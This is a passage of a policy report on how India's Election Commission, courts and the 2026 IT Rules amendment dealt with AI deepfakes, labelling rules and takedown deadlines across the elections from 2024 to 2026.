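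The rules also depend on how the party delivers the message. Since 2015 the Commission has required pre-certification for bulk voice messages sent to phones, according to a handbook passage that the Delhi High Court quoted in *Dhrone Diwan*. So the party needs a certificate to play the recording to 100,000 voters by phone, but not to post it on its own Facebook page.

### The general election after 6 May

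Videos of Modi and of Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, dancing went online on the day the Commission sent its letter. Kolkata police ordered two social media users to delete a post and threatened them with legal action. Firstpost connects the order to the Banerjee video. The police acted against the users under criminal procedure law; the Commission's letter did not cover individuals.

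Eight days later, the Commission published a summary of its enforcement, *Commission’s second Suo motu report on two month’s enforcement of MCC* (2024). The Commission had received about 425 major complaints from parties and candidates since March, and had acted on or closed 400 of them. After complaints from the Congress, it had a post removed from the X account BJP4Karnataka and ordered an FIR over morphed images of Congress leaders on the Instagram account Bol Himachal. The report does not identify either item as AI-made. It does not mention deepfakes or the three-hour limit, so it provides no evidence that any party removed a post in time or warned anyone.

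The Commission sometimes acted quickly on other violations. According to the same report, citizens filed more than 422,000 complaints through the Commission's cVIGIL app and website, and officials resolved 88.7% of those they acted on in an average of under 100 minutes. But the app does not let people report online violations, according to a BOOM headline. The Commission's August 2024 training slides for election officials summarise the May letter but do not mention the three-hour limit or the duty to warn.

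### Delhi and Bihar in 2025

The best-documented complaint in Delhi after the January advisory concerned recorded phone calls. The petitioners in *Dhrone Diwan* objected to a voice message they considered vilifying, and asked whether the Commission had certified it for the AAP. On 28 January the Commission told Delhi's chief electoral officer to investigate and report by the next day. The case shows that the Commission could act quickly, but it provides little evidence about AI labels because the judgment does not describe the voice as AI-made.

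For *Loudspeakers To Language Models*, Rizwan and Srivastava (2025) interviewed party workers and consultants in Bihar that August and found that some AI campaign videos lacked the required label. The Janata Dal (United), the party of Chief Minister Nitish Kumar, had made 16 or 17 AI videos in which the comic-book hero Chacha Chaudhary admires the state's new roads. One had more than 400,000 views and no AI label, though few voters probably mistook the cartoon for a recording. More seriously, Raj Abhishek's firm, Political Hub, was making AI videos of Modi speaking local dialects and sending them to voters on WhatsApp. Abhishek said that the videos carried no watermark and that voters often could not tell them from real speeches. Another firm, Rajyatantra, said it did disclose AI material on social media.

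All this happened before the Model Code came into force for the Bihar election. Rizwan and Srivastava write that the advisories carried "no real weight" when the Code was not in force and that enforcement was patchy. Parties could therefore circulate unlabelled material for months before the Commission's rules had much effect.

The Commission did respond to some videos. LatestLY (2025) reported that on 16 August it posted a fact-check calling a Congress video alleging vote theft AI-generated and misleading. In September, the Congress's Bihar unit posted a 36-second AI video of Modi and his late mother. After a BJP official complained, Delhi police registered an FIR against unnamed persons, although the complaint identified the party unit that had shared the video, according to BOOM's *FIR Filed Against Congress for AI Clip on PM Modi, Late Mother*. The Patna High Court eventually ordered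 the video's removal.

The Commission reminded Bihar's parties of the labelling rule on 9 October and issued its stricter advisory on 24 October. The next day the BJP complained to the Commission that Tejashwi Yadav, a leader of the rival Rashtriya Janata Dal (RJD), had posted an AI video on Facebook defaming Nitish Kumar and the deputy chief minister. IANS's *BJP files complaint against Tejashwi Yadav over AI-generated video* reports that the party sought penal action and asked for Meta to remove the video, relying on the Model Code and the 1951 Act's ban on false statements about candidates. The report does not mention the BJP citing the previous day's advisory.

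The only substantial figures came from the Bihar police, whose Economic Offences Unit had registered 21 FIRs over election posts by 29 October, six of them for AI deepfakes, and identified 17 links to AI videos. Officers accused the BJP, the Congress and the RJD of spreading religious and caste hatred from verified accounts, according to Patna Press' *EOU Files FIRs Against BJP, Congress and RJD for Hate Posts* (2025). The unit had sent platforms takedown notices for the AI videos, and by 3 November officials said all 17 links were blocked, according to Patna Press' *Bihar EOU Takes Strong Action Against Fake AI Videos Ahead of Polls* (2025).

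These figures cover what police found and do not measure how many party videos carried labels. Neither report gives the time each link was removed, so the speed of removal is also uncertain. Some may have come down within hours of a notice and others only after several days, close to the first phase of voting on 6 November.

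## Court cases, platform rules and the state elections of 2026

On 8 May 2024, the Delhi High Court took up a petition by Rajat Sharma, the chairman and editor-in-chief of the broadcaster India TV. Sharma wanted the government to block apps and websites that make deepfakes. He also wanted an officer to act on complaints within 12 hours, or within six if the deepfake showed a public figure. The two judges, who had closed the Lawyer's Voice case six days earlier, were less patient this time. They called deepfakes "a major problem" and told the central government, "You are not taking any action", Thapliyal reported. Sharma's requests did not depend on the election then under way, and the court kept the case open.

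### Petitions for a general policy

The Delhi High Court heard Sharma's petition together with one that a lawyer, Chaitanya Rohilla, had filed in 2023. On 20 November 2024, the day before a hearing, the IT ministry set up a committee on deepfakes. In its order of 21 November, *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024), the court gave the government a week to name the committee's members. It told the committee to study foreign law, including the European Union's, to hear from platforms, telecom companies, websites that provide deepfakes, and victims, and to report "preferably within three months". The nine seats went to officials from the IT and home ministries, researchers, an industry body and a lawyer, and none went to the Commission.

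Four months later the committee had met twice. In its status report, the ministry said that deepfakes had "no fixed definition", according to ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* (2025). Meta had told the committee that sophisticated users can easily remove watermarks and labels. The ministry asked for three more months, according to The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report* (2025). Storyboard18 reported that the court set the next hearing for 21 July 2025. Since then, the committee does not appear to have published a final report, and the court does not appear to have issued a judgment in the case. Meanwhile, the government has amended the IT Rules on some of the subjects the committee was discussing, including compulsory labels.

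The Supreme Court also cited the unfinished case in declining to hear a petition about elections. Narendra Kumar Goswami, an advocate, wanted the Commission to set up a monitoring cell that would pre-certify political advertisements made with AI, order takedowns in real time and keep a public archive of debunked deepfakes, and he wanted the Model Code to prohibit undisclosed AI content. On 16 May 2025, in *Narendra Kumar Goswami versus Union of India & Ors* (2025), the judges wrote that the Delhi High Court was already considering "these very issues" and left it to Goswami to ask to join Rohilla's case.

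That was only partly true, because Rohilla's case was about deepfakes in general and the November order did not require the Commission to do anything. The Delhi High Court had sent one petitioner complaining about election deepfakes to the Commission, and the Supreme Court was now sending another to the Delhi High Court.

During the Delhi state election of early 2025, the High Court handled *Dhrone Diwan*, the case about recorded campaign calls, much as it had handled *Lawyer's Voice*. The petitioners asked for guidelines for identifying malicious material, publication of every advertising certificate, and a postponement of the vote. On 29 January the court refused to postpone the vote and told the Commission to take whatever action the law warranted once the state's chief electoral officer had reported. The judges closed the case without waiting for the report, expressing their "hope and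 trust" that the authorities would act.

The Gujarat High Court went further in *Vikas Vijay Nair Versus State Of Gujarat & Others* (2026), which began as a request for new law on AI videos. On 10 April 2026, before the platforms had replied, the judges ordered the platforms to join Sahyog, a government portal for sending takedown notices, and to meet the deadlines in the amended IT Rules. The court made no new rules and was enforcing, at the government's urging, a policy the government had already written.

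### Orders against particular videos

Courts have been much more willing to act against a specific video. On 17 September 2025, a week after the Congress's Bihar unit posted an AI-generated clip of Narendra Modi and his late mother, the Patna High Court ordered the party to take it down. *Patna HC orders Congress to take down AI-generated video* (Mishra, 2025) reports that the clip carried the words "AI GENERATED", so the party had followed the main request in the Commission's January advisory.

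The Pioneer's *Patna HC directs Congress to remove AI-generated PM video* (2025) reported that the petitioners called the clip defamatory and said it broke the election statute's limits on parties. The judges based their reasoning mainly on dignity. SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi* reported their provisional view that a constitutional democracy could not accept "humiliating a sizeable class of persons". It isn't clear which class they meant, since the clip was about one politician and his mother. The order was interim, with another hearing due on 15 October, but it meant a label alone could not keep a video online.

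The reasoning is more careful in the case of Raghav Chadha, a member of the upper house who had moved from the AAP to the BJP. Chadha sued over many AI videos and morphed images. On 1 July 2026 Justice Subramonium Prasad of the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of six items within two weeks and told the platforms to hand over details of the accounts behind them. Most of the rest was satire about Chadha's change of party, which the judge said public figures must tolerate. According to SCC Online's *Public Figures Must Tolerate Political Satire, But Not Vulgar AI Deepfakes*, he ordered the six items removed because they were "profane and vulgar", not because they were likely to fool anyone. Prasad wrote that courts would have to judge such material case by case until there was comprehensive legislation.

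In August 2026 a Chandigarh court gave Meta 72 hours to remove an AI video that put the face of Sukhpal Singh Khaira, a Congress legislator in Punjab, on a fabricated body, according to the OECD's *Court Orders Meta to Remove Defamatory AI-Generated Video of Punjab MLA* (2026).

These cases suggest that courts act more readily on a named video than on a request for policy. A judge can test one clip against existing defamation law and reverse the order later if it turns out to be wrong. Timing does not seem to explain the difference. The Patna order came before the Model Code applied in Bihar, and no election was under way in the Chadha case, but the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of the posts about Gaurav Bhatia during the general election, on 16 April 2024, three days before voting began.

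The remedy works best for politicians who can afford lawyers. Bhatia, Chadha and Khaira all complained about attacks on themselves, but a voter misled by a fake has no comparable claim. Two weeks is also a long time to wait during a campaign.

### The platform rules of February 2026

The government notified its amendment to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and it took effect ten days later. It introduced the legal term "synthetically generated information" for audio or visual content that someone has created or altered with a computer so that it appears real and viewers are likely to take it for a real person or event. The definition excludes good-faith editing, translation, accessibility changes and ordinary documents, provided they do not produce a false record, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026).

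Under that wording, the content need not involve AI. The rules seem to cover the edited recording of Amit Shah, since that cut was clearly not good-faith editing. A platform could still argue that the definition is meant for fabricated people and events, and no court seems to have settled the question.

Platforms that let people make or spread synthetic content must label it prominently. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata that identifies the system used to make it, and they may not let users remove the label or the metadata. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask users before they post whether the content is synthetic, and then use technical tools to check the answer.

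Platforms also now have three hours to obey a court order or government notice, down from 36. Bar and Bench (2026) lists the other cuts, including one from 24 hours to two for certain urgent complaints. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) includes impersonation among those complaints. Jayant Mehta had complained about the 24-hour deadline in court in May 2024. Voters who spot a fake of somebody else apparently still cannot trigger the two-hour deadline.

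The draft of October 2025 would have required a label covering 10% of the screen. The final rules dropped the figure. The Commission kept its own 10% standard for campaign material, so the two sets of requirements now differ:

| | Commission's advisory of October 2025 | IT Rules from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Parties, candidates and their campaigns | Platforms |
| Label | 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip | "Prominent", with no fixed size |
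| Removal | Three hours after a report, from official party accounts | Three hours after a court order or government notice |
| Consequence of ignoring it | None specified | Possible loss of immunity for what users post |

Anyone can check compliance with the Commission's standard by measuring, but a party that ignores it faces no stated penalty. Platforms risk losing their legal immunity under a standard that they and the government could interpret differently. A flexible rule makes sense for platforms, though, because they handle everything from film trailers to voice notes.

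### The state elections of April 2026

The first large test came almost at once, when on 15 March 2026 the Commission announced elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry. Voting ran from 9 to 29 April, with the count on 4 May, Scroll reported.

Days after the announcement, the Commission ordered parties, candidates, organisations and individuals to get approval for political advertisements before publishing them on social media, television or radio, or in bulk voice messages. News On AIR's *EC mandates pre certification of political ads on electronic and digital media* (2026) also describes a new appeal committee in each state and a duty on candidates to disclose their genuine social media accounts. Nothing in that account extends the order to ordinary posts, so the four clips in the Lawyer's Voice petition would still not have needed certificates.

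The larger change was in enforcement. The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), released on 19 April, reported that officials had "identified and acted upon" more than 11,000 posts and links since 15 March, or about 300 a day. Facebook had received only 21 takedown orders from the Commission in the sixteen months to April 2024. The two figures measure different things, but the difference in scale is large.

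The Commission did not break down the total of 11,000 posts, so the number involving deepfakes is unknown. The total includes breaches of the Model Code, threats to law and order, and "false narratives against polling process or machinery", whether or not they were made with AI. "Acted upon" covers police cases, clarifications and rebuttals as well as removals. The Commission also did not explain how officials chose the posts or say how quickly platforms responded. It still does not appear to publish the data on deepfakes that Lawyer's Voice requested in 2024.

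The same press note says platforms must deal with misleading or unlawful AI content within three hours of learning of it. The May 2024 advisory had applied that limit only to parties. State officers with powers under the Information Technology Act now send the notices, so the Commission's requests to platforms are backed by a legal threat. Previously, the Commission relied on a voluntary code.

Parties and platforms did not reliably label AI-made election videos. The Quint's fact-checkers found at least 19 such videos between January and April 2026 that neither the account nor the platform had labelled, and official party accounts had shared several of them. The Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy, a diaspora group based in the Netherlands, classified 432 Facebook and Instagram posts from the Assam campaign as probably AI-generated, with 45.4 million views between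 them. It also alleged 119 breaches of the Model Code and said nobody had acted on them. The group used its own detection method and was highly critical of how the election was run, so its totals need some caution. The Quint's smaller count is easier to check, and it shows that parties were still posting unlabelled AI videos after both sets of rules were in force.

The Assam group also found that much of the material went up months before the Model Code applied. The three-hour limit starts with a notice, so it does little about a story voters have been hearing since winter.

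It is also unclear whether the 48-hour silence period before polls close applies to social media. In its note, the Commission tells social media companies to respect the period, but section 126 of the Representation of the People Act, which creates it, refers to cinema, television and "similar apparatus". A Commission panel proposed in 2019 that parliament extend the section to digital media, but parliament has not done so.

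### The free-speech objection

In late March, Kerala police opened a case against an X user and X itself over an AI video of Modi and the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar. The FIR alleges that the user posted it with the "intention of causing riots in society", according to The Wire. Kerala Kaumudi's *Defamatory video targeting Prime Minister Narendra Modi and CEC* (2026) reported that police added X as an accused after it refused to remove the video.

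The police defended the case by saying that the video could mislead the public, weaken the credibility of constitutional institutions and harm a free and fair election. They said they had learned of the video partly from the Commission's officials, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala Police register case over AI-generated video targeting PM, ECI* (2026). Pinarayi Vijayan, then Kerala's chief minister, called the case a sign of "intolerance of criticism", according to The Wire's *Kerala Police File FIR Against X, User Over AI Video Featuring PM*.

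The Commission had helped to start a criminal case over a video about its own head. Whatever the video's merits, that would be awkward for any regulator, and it is worse for one whose impartiality is already in dispute. Tech Policy Press raises the same problem about the labelling advisory. A false claim about polling hours needs quick removal, but "undermining credibility" is a much looser charge that could describe a good deal of ordinary political mockery.

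When the government notified the new rules, the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in a statement published by NewsClick (2026) that the three-hour limit turns platforms into "rapid fire censors". According to Newsreel Asia, platforms have an incentive to remove posts because they carry the legal risk if they leave up an unlawful one, while a user whose lawful post disappears has little time to object and may wait much longer to get it back. The amendment strengthens that incentive by assuring platforms that they will not lose their immunity for removing synthetic content under the rules.

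The Chadha case illustrates how hard these judgments are. A High Court judge reviewed dozens of items, with lawyers arguing both sides, and found that most were lawful satire. A moderator with three hours to act on a police notice will probably distinguish satire from unlawful content less carefully.

Removals were already rising before the new deadline. Meta restricted more than 41,000 pieces of content in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, according to *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026). The article also describes a journalist who received notices from police inspectors and said their superiors knew nothing about the notices. In July 2026, police filed a criminal case against the head of Meta India over AI videos of Modi, according to Indian press reports relayed in Bernama's *Indian Police Probing Meta Over AI-generated Modi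 Videos* (2026).

Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral, which is hard to dispute. In the Gujarat case, the central government argued that India already had enough law and that the problem was platforms that ignored it. It complained in an affidavit that one company had formally answered only 13 of 94 notices since 2024. But according to the same affidavit, the company had disabled 864 of the 1,160 links in those notices, about three quarters, so the complaint was partly about missing formal replies.

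Several cases challenge the wider takedown system. On 4 February 2026, days before the amendment, the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani asked the Bombay High Court to halt the Sahyog portal, according to Particle.news' *Kunal Kamra, Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay High Court to Halt Sahyog Portal*. They argued that it let officials order removals without the notice and hearing that the formal blocking procedure provides. The central government says that the Karnataka High Court has already upheld the portal in a case brought by X. By late October, a High Court had ruled that the authorities must notify users affected by takedown orders, although the rules do not require this, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). None of these cases appears to have suspended the three-hour limit. Notifying users would help with the worst of the problem, since people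 can't challenge an order they don't know about.

### Preparations for 2027

Seven states vote in 2027: Goa, Gujarat, Himachal Pradesh, Manipur, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand. In July 2026 the Commission held a conference for more than 260 of its media officers, with sessions on tackling misinformation, according to ANI's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026). In October its teams began visiting the five states that vote first, The New Indian Express' *EC teams to visit 5 poll-bound states from this week* (2026) reported. They had reached Meerut in Uttar Pradesh by 2 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EC Team Reviews UP Poll Preparedness in Meerut* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have announced new AI rules for these elections, so its October 2025 advisory still applies.

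Intelligence officials expect much more fake material than before. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said hostile groups would try to push out 100 to 150 deepfake videos a day, against five to ten in normal times, to overwhelm fact-checkers. The official gives no basis for these figures, and similar predictions in 2024 proved far too high. But convincing fakes in Hindi or Punjabi have become much cheaper to make since then, so those earlier errors offer only limited reassurance. The officials are more specifically worried about WhatsApp in rural areas, where they think people are less likely to recognise a fake.
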